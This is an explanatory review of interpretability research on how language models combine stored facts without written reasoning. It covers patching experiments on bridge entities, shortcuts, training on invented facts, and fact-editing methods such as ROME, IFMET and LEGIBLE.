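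Using a donor question whose remaining relation differs from the recipient's directly tests whether the copied state already contains the answer. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* uses this design. In the running example, this would mean copying Lennon's state from "Imagine performer spouse" into "Halo performer mother". If the state represents Lennon, the model should answer "Julia Lennon", which is not the answer to either original question.

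A model doesn't automatically learn a shared representation of each entity. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer on invented facts, then replaced its representation of the unnamed subject with one of the same entity taken from a single fact. Early in training, the replacement usually made the model lose the right answer, although the model soon answered its two-hop training questions almost perfectly. Replacements worked more often as the model learned to answer new two-hop questions. They worked first with single facts that had been part of two-hop training, and later with other facts. Random noise at the same position lowered accuracy, which confirms that the model was using that position.

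The 99.5% figure depends on favorable conditions. It comes from one model trained only on such chains, with 200 single-token entities and 10 relations. Massoli and colleagues also kept only the questions on which the model had reached the expected point in the chain, about half of them at pass four. In a model trained on ordinary text, an entity can have several names of several tokens each, and the model may be able to reach the answer in other ways. The experiment shows that a transformer can represent an entity independently of how it reached that entity, but not how often large language models do so.

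### Replacing Texas with California

The best-known replacement in a commercial model is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin".

To find how the model represented Texas, they trained a substitute for its MLP layers. It has 30 million features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable concept. They traced which features influenced one another on this prompt and grouped related ones by hand under labels such as "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital".

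The researchers then tested the groups in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and barely affected "Texas". The model therefore identified the state and the need to name a capital at least partly separately.

To replace Texas, they first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified the "California" features. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still named Dallas. Some replacements needed stronger activation, particularly when the new place was not a U.S. state.

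This test is less strict than copying a natural state because its strength is adjustable, and a strong enough intervention might produce Sacramento through an unusual pathway. The example was also selected from the method's successes, and Lindsey and colleagues write that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that a shortcut contributes to the answer alongside the route through Texas.

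*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers more questions with a weaker test. For 100 questions about capitals, an automated version of the method found features for the unnamed state or country in 97 cases. Doubling the features' activity made the right answer more likely, and setting their activity to zero made it less likely. This shows that the answer depends on these features in many questions, but not that replacing the state or country with another would change the answer to the new one's capital.

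Later work at Anthropic replaces concepts along directions from the Jacobian lens, which needs no substitute model. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that two-hop replacements succeeded in 54–70% of cases in Anthropic's study, but in 52%, 29% and 6% of cases in three other models, including looped ones. A low rate doesn't prove that a model lacks a bridge entity. In looped models, the original content persisted from pass to pass, but a change made along one lens's directions did not.

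### When the subject is an image

A question about a picture can also leave its subject unnamed. If a vision-language model is shown a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in, the model must first recognize the glacier and then recall Argentina. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared such questions with text-only versions. They dropped every image that the model misidentified, so that failed recognition could not explain wrong answers.

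Eleven of 14 models recalled fewer facts from images than from names. The gap was large in the LLaVA family, which connects an image encoder to an existing text model. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 28% of the image questions correctly, while the text model it was built on answered 44% of the written ones. Gemma-3-12B, whose training included images from the start, scored 40% on both sets of questions.

The researchers then added noise to the name or the image and estimated which layers could undo its effect when restored. With names, the text models showed the familiar early site at the subject's tokens. Three LLaVA models had no such site at the image tokens, but Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. Similarly, classifiers could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle or late layers of the LLaVA models, but from all layers of the other two. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that LLaVA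 models recognize the subject too late for the early MLP layers to supply facts about it.

To test this, they recorded early MLP outputs at the subject's name in the text model and copied them into the LLaVA model. For each pair of models, they used 100 questions that only the text model had answered correctly. The transfer repaired 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when they chose the positions at random and 13% for back-patching.

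This supports the explanation, but the comparison is biased in the method's favor. The researchers chose each position by estimating where the transfer would make the text model's answer most likely, and that answer was correct for all these questions. The copied outputs may also already contain "Argentina", in which case the image model doesn't have to look up the country itself. Copying outputs for a glacier in another country would test whether the answer changes with the subject.

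Prompting the models to reason in writing also helped, although LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point. Pixtral-Large-124B improved from 56% to 71% accuracy on images, but only from 68% to 72% on text. Once a model has written the subject's name, its lowest layers can process that name like any other word.

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) altered concepts inside vision-language models, using directions from a version of the Jacobian lens that covers both images and text. These interventions could redirect answers to multi-step reasoning questions and influence more than one aspect of the later reasoning. The effects were generally stronger when they represented a concept by directions for a set of tokens rather than for its name alone.

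## Does the model always go through the unnamed subject?

A model could complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" without looking up John Lennon's wife. Many texts about the song also mention Yoko Ono, so the model may have learned a shortcut, a direct link between the two that does not use the bridge entity, John Lennon. In that case, a restoration test on this question would locate the direct link rather than a second hop.

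Shortcuts can also distort averages. Suppose two-thirds of the correct answers in a test set depend on direct links that take effect around layer 8, and the rest depend on a second lookup around layer 20. The average map would have its highest peak near layer 8, even though no second hop happens there.

### How shortcuts arise

The most obvious source is co-occurrence in the training data. A model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so if "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often appear in the same documents, the title alone makes her name more likely.

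A model can also get questions right by giving a popular answer. If "English" is the right answer to 30% of a test set's questions about official languages, a model that always answers "English" scores 30% on them without using either fact. Biran and colleagues used shortened prompts to filter out many such cases.

Some descriptions also work as names. Writers so often call Andrew Johnson "the 17th US president" that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him. A question about the 17th president's birthday would then have only one hop in practice.

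A shortcut can work even when the model lacks one of the facts. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers removed their knowledge of the first hop.

### Removing questions that allow shortcuts

The test set SOCRATES leaves out questions whose named subject and answer might have appeared together in training, and questions that a model could guess from the popularity of an answer or from part of the wording. The results depend heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models combined the two facts without written reasoning in 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

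A test that finds where a model performs the second hop on questions about countries may not apply to other questions. Models answer hardly any questions about years correctly, so there is little to trace.

Filtering also requires knowing what is in the model's training data. Developers of many leading models don't publish that data, so researchers can make co-occurrence unlikely but can't rule it out.

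### Teaching models invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They wrote 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. For 450 chains, the training data included both facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the two-hop questions were used as the test. With 30 wordings of each item, the dataset had 68,580 question–answer pairs.

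They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data. The models learned the separate facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy on the test questions stayed at chance. The two open models showed no sign of partial success either, since they assigned the right city about the same probability as a random city from another question.

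| Source of the two facts | Two-hop accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above zero |
| Both invented, supplied in the prompt | Above zero |
| First invented, second known from the original training | About 20% |

When two facts appear in the same document, the model may be able to take a shortcut, because "Russ" then helps to predict "Showing" directly. If the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall them from its weights, since it can use attention to read both.

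The last row is the best evidence that models can combine two stored facts. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts about fictional people, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked two-hop questions that also required a real fact, such as who created her favorite language. Across 17 sets of facts and 63 types of question, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had combined every pair it could recall, it would have answered roughly 0.99 × 0.65 = 64% of the two-hop questions correctly. It answered about 20% correctly, so it combined fewer than a third of these pairs.

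Balesni and colleagues consider shortcuts impossible in this design because no text connects the fictional person with the final answer. That is convincing for facts about programming languages, but a person's name might hint at some other facts. In one of their examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname.

### Is the second fact stored too low?

If each invented fact were stored at a random depth, layer order alone would not explain why accuracy with two invented facts is near zero. The model could fail when Hay's birthplace is stored below the layer where it identifies Hay, but about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, which would leave accuracy near 50%.

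Balesni and colleagues tested the explanation by training the first facts only into layers 0–12 of Llama 3 and the second facts only into layers 12–24. They then trained all layers on the demonstration questions. Accuracy did not improve when the model answered without writing out its steps. Having both facts in suitable layers is evidently not enough for a model to connect them.

They also rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity at the description token after layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have found the birthplace if it had represented Hay correctly.

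They hypothesize that the model learns "Hay" in two unconnected roles, as the output of one fact and the input of another, and that the two representations don't match. They don't explain why a real second fact makes such a difference. Perhaps the original training used facts about Scala in many contexts, which made them accessible from more kinds of hidden state than an invented fact.

### Do models need to see facts combined in training?

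Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested the role of context by training small models from scratch. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes such as a birthday. They divided the people into two groups, with no friendships or enmities between the groups. Every person's individual facts appeared in the training text, but only one group also appeared in two-hop statements.

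Models trained only on separate facts correctly answered about 97% of single-hop questions and almost no two-hop ones. Adding two-hop statements that did not name the person in the middle raised two-hop accuracy for the exposed group to 54% with ordinary sentences and 71% with structured triples. The best mixture reached 76%. Statements that named that person left accuracy at 2% when used alone. For people in the other group, accuracy was 1–2% with every mixture.

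Karmim and colleagues conclude that models can combine facts about people only after training on text that combines facts about those people. But a training sentence that gives the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend already contains the answer to the two-hop question, so the 76% may partly measure recall of memorized combinations. Karmim and colleagues also suggest that the models learned associations for particular people, not a general way to combine facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions never exceeded 2%, which is consistent with this interpretation.

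The result also seems to conflict with the 20% that Balesni and colleagues found, since their fictional people never appeared in two-hop statements. But in that experiment only the first person was new, and the bridge entity was familiar, like Scala. Exposure may matter mainly for the bridge entity and the facts about it.

### How well do recent models do without written reasoning?

Larger models do much better on real facts. A set of questions from January 2026 combines facts that rarely appear together, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" Each question type has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

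| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Claude and Gemini come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 written after the question. These filler tokens add no information, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's reasoning mode can't be switched off, so the test counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. Gemini could still have reasoned without the interface reporting it, but the risk is small.

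In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff assembled 43 benchmarks and used prompts and output constraints to keep models from writing any reasoning before their answer. On the multi-hop lookup task, GPT-5.5 scored 63%, and OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with chains of up to ten hops.

Lookup tasks may provide little evidence about factual recall if the prompt supplies the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly when its prompt contained tables of the relevant facts and repeated the question. A handmade question tests Astra's stored knowledge more directly. The model has to work out which inventor gave a city's international airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The right answer is the same in every row below.

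| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

If Astra had a direct link to the answer, the longer descriptions should matter less. The decline suggests that it has to resolve at least some of them. But each row covers only 20 or 50 attempts at the same question, so the gap between 70% and 62% could be chance. Astra reportedly passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once, as does the small looped model in which bridge entities appeared in order.

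### Evidence that models compute in steps

Accuracy doesn't show the order in which a model finds the intermediate results. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for that order in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and filler such as a row of dots follows the question.

The logit lens showed the first number at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered incorrectly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

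They then tested whether the answer depends on the filler dots. They took two questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied what later tokens read from the dots in the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second run's predictions. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

The answer therefore depends on information at the filler positions. But since both questions add the same number, the copied states might already contain the sum. A second experiment, on the task with two facts, narrows this down a little. Copying only the positions where one of the numbers was readable produced most of the effect, and copying the others produced almost none.

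These tasks combine recall with arithmetic, and in a question about two elements, one wrong fact is enough to change the sum. They give good evidence of intermediate results, but they don't test a second lookup that depends on the first.

### When the answer becomes readable first

If a model resolves each hop in turn, the first bridge entity should become readable before the final answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on questions with up to four hops. They again read the first bridge entity at the end of the named subject and the answer at the end of the prompt. The table shows their unfiltered averages for Llama 3 8B.

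| Hops | First bridge entity, average layer | Answer, average layer | Answer readable strictly earlier | Answer readable earlier or at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

Liu and colleagues call the reversed order layer-order inversion. On average, it occurs only in four-hop questions, and in GPT-J it does not occur at any number of hops. With four hops, the first bridge entity in GPT-J became readable at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.

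The percentages cover only the 258, 185 and 116 questions in which both names were readable. Llama 3 correctly answered 609, 330 and 275 questions of these lengths, so the reversed order appeared in about 16%, 26% and 29% of all its correct answers. For many of the others, the order is unknown.

When the answer is readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, it can't have come from the bridge entity at the layer where that entity was first readable, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The model may have used a shortcut, the bridge entity may have been present earlier in a form that Patchscopes could not read, or the early reading of the answer may have been a coincidence.

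### Could noisy readings produce the reversed order?

One accidental match in a low layer is enough to determine the earliest readable layer. Suppose the answer is "English", and the text generated from any low layer has a 3% chance of mentioning English whatever the hidden state contains. The chance of at least one match in ten layers is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%. For a rare name, it would be close to zero. If longer chains end in common answers more often, the reversed order could become more frequent without any change in how the model works.

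To remove such coincidences, Liu and colleagues filtered the generated texts by similarity to the question, discarding the least similar 90% either across the whole dataset or separately for each question. They also tried ignoring the lowest layers. Most filters made little difference, and they report the two strictest in detail.

Without filtering, the answer appeared 1.4 layers before the bridge entity for four-hop questions in Llama 3. Filtering each question separately reduced the gap to 0.8 layers, and filtering across the dataset reduced it to 0.2. The order is still inverted, but only very slightly under the dataset-wide filter.

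Similarity is also an imperfect test. If a question asks for an official language, a text about English resembles the question even if the hidden state contains nothing about the right country. A better control would use a second question with the same relations but a different named subject and answer. If the first question's answer were readable just as early when the model processes the second question, the reading would reflect a guess about likely answers. Liu and colleagues report no such control and don't remove questions that allow shortcuts.

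### Does the model use the early answer?

Liu and colleagues checked this with their corruption tests, which copy single states from a run with a noised subject into an intact run. They tested states at the subject and at the last five tokens of the prompt.

| Where they corrupted the run | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Low layers at the last tokens | Stronger effect than at the subject, growing with the number of hops | Much weaker effect than at the subject |

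Attention outputs in the upper layers at the last token also mattered, and more so for longer chains.

Liu and colleagues interpret the low-layer effect as an "intuition-like signal", an early recall of the answer that influences the final choice. However, the two kinds of evidence don't agree well. GPT-J depends strongly on the low layers at the last tokens but shows no reversed order in its averages, while corrupting those layers has much less effect in Llama 3, which does show the reversed order.

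The corruption test also can't show what information the model used. A corrupted low-layer state could be missing the final answer, the subject's name, or something related to that name. Replacing the state with one from another question would be a more specific test.

### Broad recall followed by selection

Liu and colleagues propose that models recall many related entities early and select among them later. In the running example, this would work as follows:

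1. Low MLP layers at "Imagine" make several associated names available, perhaps both John Lennon and Yoko Ono.
2. Later tokens add to this recall from the context. At the last token, the combination of "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" may favor Yoko Ono before Lennon is readable.
3. Attention in the upper layers selects the name that fits the question.

Models can then fail in two ways even if they know every separate fact. The right name may be too weak in the low layers, or the upper layers may not select it. When the models answered incorrectly, Liu and colleagues could read the later entities from the low layers less often, especially at the last token. In the upper layers, the answer often did not stand out from the bridge entities.

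This is also why they think back-patching works by strengthening early recall of the answer rather than by allowing a second lookup. The repairs alone don't show which explanation is right, because the copied state may contain the bridge entity, the answer or both.

The proposal usefully allows for shortcuts, but it is hard to disprove because Liu and colleagues treat hop-by-hop computation only as the most probable path. Their framework therefore accommodates either order, whether the bridge entity or the answer becomes readable first. Their results show that a bridge entity doesn't always become readable before the answer. They don't show that models usually skip the bridge entity, particularly on two-hop questions, where it does become readable first on average.

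Replacing the bridge entity gives stronger evidence about whether the model uses it. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with Texas and California, the original answer depended partly on the state and partly on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a model can use both routes on one prompt. When a replacement doesn't produce the new answer, as happened in many of Shi's cases, the model may have used a shortcut or failed to recall the second fact. Repeating the replacements on questions with and without likely shortcuts would help distinguish these explanations.

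## Does the place of recall show where to edit a fact?

If a test finds the weights that store a fact, rewriting those weights should change every answer that depends on the fact. Meng and colleagues tested their own hypothesis this way. They used a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to write false facts into one of the MLP layers that causal tracing had pointed to, then checked whether the model's answers changed.

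### How ROME writes a fact

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key is the vector that enters W at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is what the layer then adds to the hidden state. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. Compute the key k* for "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
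2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k* returns v*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

After the edit, the layer's output for any key k is:

new output = Wk + (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C is a matrix that summarizes the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. The fraction at the end equals 1 for the Space Needle. A subject with a fraction of 0.1 receives a tenth of the change.

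Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each inserting a false fact. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered this figure to 40.4%.

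They also tried the edit at other tokens and layers. It generalized best at the last subject token around layer 18, close to where restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts.

However, the edits apply narrowly. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A forum post, *But is it really in Rome?*, reports from a few examples that an edit mostly works only when the prompt contains the subject tokens used to make it. That would be a serious obstacle for two-hop questions that don't name the subject.

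### Does tracing predict which layer to edit?

Tracing and editing results matched when averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they also match for individual facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work better at layers where its tracing effect is large.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they restored windows of five MLP layers and recorded how much of the lost probability each window recovered. They then edited the same fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success as a share of the largest possible improvement:

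rewrite score = (P(new answer) after the edit − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explains:

| Factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
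| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds only 0.1 percentage points.

The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Much of the variance therefore probably comes from the last layer's poor results, and there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But this can't fully explain why tracing added so little. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Tracing results and editing success had their clearest positive relationship when the model was trained to give the right answer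 despite a noised subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing and has little practical use.

One reply is that the original hypothesis already allowed for this. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, so an edit to one of them should work wherever the original fact is stored. That fits the missing correlation among middle layers, but ROME also worked outside the middle, at layers 1 and 25 of 28. The conjecture also weakens the case that ROME confirms where facts are stored, because an edit that works at almost any layer is little evidence of where the fact was before.

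Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers contribute. They still see value in causal tracing, which helped to identify the last subject token as a good position for edits. In their view, tracing shows which hidden states carry a fact, not which weights are best to change. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* reaches a similar conclusion by searching for the best possible edit to the hidden states at a given place. It gives an example in which the edits seem to be strong evidence for a location that is clearly wrong.

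### Edits that carry over to only one of the two hops

All these edits were tested on questions that name the subject. Two-hop questions are a harder test, because the model has to combine the new fact with another. Suppose an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. In "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", the edited fact comes first and the prompt names its subject. In "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", the edited fact comes second and Spain is the bridge entity.

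Zhang and colleagues compared the two cases in GPT-J, using about 300 questions of each kind. They edited layers 3–8 with PMET, a later method that writes a fact at the last token of its subject, as ROME does. The table shows how often the unedited model gave the old answer and the edited model gave the new one.

| Position of the edited fact | Prompt format | Old answer before the edit | New answer after the edit |
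|---|---|---|---|
| First | Question | 50.62% | 64.29% |
| Second | Question | 41.72% | 2.93% |
| First | Sentence to complete | 20.31% | 43.37% |
| Second | Sentence to complete | 18.63% | 4.60% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the second hop draws on deeper MLP layers, which still hold the old fact. They also cite their erasure tests as evidence, but those tests don't show that the deeper layers retrieve the old fact.

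The low accuracy has other possible explanations. PMET's edit takes effect when layers 3–8 receive a particular key, which comes from the name "Spain". In the Barcelona question, the model may not represent Spain until after layer 8, or may represent it in a form that doesn't match the key. The model may also answer "Madrid" through a shortcut from Barcelona that doesn't involve Spain. A second copy of the fact in deeper layers is still plausible, since the synthetic transformers that Wang, Yue and colleagues trained seemed to need one.

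### Editing deep layers as well

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, IFMET, edits the model twice. It first applies the usual PMET edit. It then uses a two-hop prompt that ends in the edited fact, such as the question about Barcelona's country, to change layers 16–20 at the last token.

On a benchmark of questions with two to four hops, this raised accuracy from 11.2% to 23.0% when the model answered without written reasoning. Most of the gain came from questions with edits toward the end of the chain, where accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4%. The model gave the old answer to these questions 24.3% of the time, down from 41.9%.

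To see which parts of the procedure matter, they removed or changed one at a time. The table gives the results for GPT-J on a smaller set of questions:

| Procedure | Multi-hop accuracy | New answer preferred when the prompt names the subject | Neighboring facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only (PMET) | 15.9% | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| Both stages (IFMET) | 28.4% | 99.6% | 69.9% |
| Second stage only | 23.1% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
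| Both, but with a single-hop prompt in the second | 17.7% | 100% | 77.7% |
| Both, but with the second in early layers | 15.1% | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Both, but with the second not at the last token | 18.1% | 88.2% | 78.6% |

The improvement depends on combining deep layers, the last token and a two-hop prompt. Results were similar in Llama 2 7B, where multi-hop accuracy rose from 16.4% to 28.4%. In both models, the full procedure changed more neighboring facts than PMET did.

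The single-hop variant is the most informative about storage. It also edited the deep layers, and the model learned the new fact perfectly for prompts that name Spain, but multi-hop accuracy hardly improved. If those layers held one entry for Spain's capital that every question used, an edit with either kind of prompt should have changed the answer to all of them. Instead, the edit seems tied to the hidden states that the editing prompt produces.

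IFMET's success therefore shows that the deep layers are a useful place to write an answer to two-hop questions, but not that the old fact was stored there. Zhang and colleagues also built the editing prompts from the same relations as the test questions, so the two resemble each other, and part of the gain may come from making the model output "Hartford" for a familiar type of question.

### Fine-tuning produces the opposite pattern

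Shi found the reverse in three newer models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. After ordinary fine-tuning on a new fact, the models answered 81–89% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact came last, but only about 30% when it came first and was followed by an unedited fact.

The two studies added new facts to the model in very different ways. PMET changes a few early MLP layers so that they respond to the subject's name. Shi trained small additional matrices on the attention and MLP layers throughout the model, using the new statement and six paraphrases. This training rewards the model for producing the new answer but doesn't specify how to represent the subject or the answer at other positions.

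The position of the edited fact also affects whether a model can answer correctly just by repeating the word it was trained to say. When the edited fact comes last, that word is the right answer, so a model could say "Hartford" in response to any question about a capital and be right here without finding Spain. When the edited fact comes first, the word names only the bridge entity, and repeating it gives a wrong answer. Fine-tuning does seem to spread beyond its target, because the models kept only 26–42% of their correct answers about other subjects of the same relation. Shi doesn't report whether the wrong answers were the newly learned word, so it is unclear how much of the 81–89% comes from models overusing it.

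Differences in models or scoring could also have caused the reversal, but Shi ruled this out by testing AlphaEdit, which writes facts into early MLP layers at the subject, on the same models and questions:

| Edited fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 58% | 30% | 39% |
| Second only | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Both | 10% | 2% | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern with PMET. Which hop fails therefore depends mainly on how the edit wrote the fact into the model, so accuracy by position doesn't show where the model originally stored it. AlphaEdit's failures on the second hop could still come from a deeper copy, a mismatched key or a shortcut.

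### Training the description token to represent the new entity

Shi's insertion experiments suggested that fine-tuned models could still perform the second lookup and lacked only the right bridge entity at the end of the description. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to represent that entity there without insertion.

Suppose the edit makes a person a citizen of Japan. LEGIBLE records the unedited model's hidden state at "Japan" in "This is about Japan". It then trains the model so that descriptions such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name end in a similar state:

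read loss = ‖state at the end of the description − recorded state‖² / ‖recorded state‖²

If the recorded state has length 10 and the description's state is 4 away from it, the loss is 16/100 = 0.16. That is also the median distance in Qwen2.5-7B after training with LEGIBLE, compared with 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning. A second term keeps the descriptions of three other people close to their original states:

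total loss = ordinary fine-tuning loss + 3 × (read loss + loss for changing the other subjects)

The model writes the descriptions itself, and the training data contain no two-hop questions. The table shows accuracy on 213 two-hop questions in which only the first hop was edited.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Neighboring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% | Not applicable |
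| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 26–42% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% | 93–99% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 46–66% |

LEGIBLE also answered 73–94% of questions correctly when only the second fact was edited, where AlphaEdit mostly failed, but AlphaEdit was much better at leaving neighboring facts unchanged. On two-hop questions about people invented by Balesni and colleagues, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3's accuracy from 17% with fine-tuning to 49%. The model scored 67% when the question named the bridge entity.

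Shi concludes that models combine facts learned this way more often than facts they already knew. The comparison may slightly overstate LEGIBLE's advantage, because training teaches the models to answer briefly, while an unedited model may start writing out its reasoning and reach the ten-token limit before it answers. LEGIBLE still scored higher under stricter scoring, at 45–53% compared with 30–37% for the original facts.

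The choice of target matters. In a control experiment, Shi changed only the target, training the description toward the output vector for the entity's name, which makes a model output that name. Accuracy was only 22–23%. With an unrelated entity's hidden state as the target, it was 15–23%.

The most direct evidence on where to edit comes from Shi's comparison of editing methods. For each method, Shi measured how often the description's hidden state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in the layers where later tokens use that state. Across 18 training variants of Qwen2.5, this share had a correlation of 0.95 with two-hop accuracy. AlphaEdit, which changes early MLP layers, reached a share of 68% and an accuracy of 53%. A weak version of LEGIBLE, which changes matrices throughout the model, reached a share of 67% and an accuracy of 51%. The hidden state after an edit therefore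 predicted accuracy well even when the edited weights were in different places.

The best layer for inserting an entity also wasn't the best one for training. In Qwen2.5, inserting the entity worked at layers 2–10. But when Shi trained the description's state to match the entity's at layer 10, the two no longer matched by layer 24, and accuracy was below 60%. Training at layer 24 gave 71%, because it changed the lower layers too and kept the entity in place for as long as later tokens used it.

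### Patching weights instead of hidden states

A successful edit doesn't show where a fact was stored, so some researchers compare versions of a model from before and after it learned something, copying selected weights from one to the other. This can distinguish a component that produces information from one that only passes it on.

Suppose training changes component A so that it outputs a signal of 2 instead of 0, but doesn't change component B, which copies A's output to the last token. Copying B's output from the trained model into the untrained one produces the signal, so activation patching identifies B as important. But copying B's weights has no effect, while copying A's weights produces the signal.

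Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, applied this idea to instruction following, such as writing an answer entirely in capital letters. They used pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models and gave both the same input. For each attention head or MLP neuron, they measured how far its tuned weights moved the base model toward the tuned one:

effect = (signal with the copied weights − signal in the base model) / (signal in the tuned model − signal in the base model)

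The signal is the similarity between a hidden state and a direction that represents the instruction. On the capital-letters task, activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed mainly to neurons in early ones. Disabling the heads damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little, and restoring the neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons carry what the model learned and the heads collect and route it.

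The method is a limited test of storage. It detects only differences between the two models, so if both can already recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle, there is nothing to copy. A changed weight might also improve the model's use of information already stored in other weights. Sun and colleagues therefore call the neurons candidate sources. They did not test factual recall.

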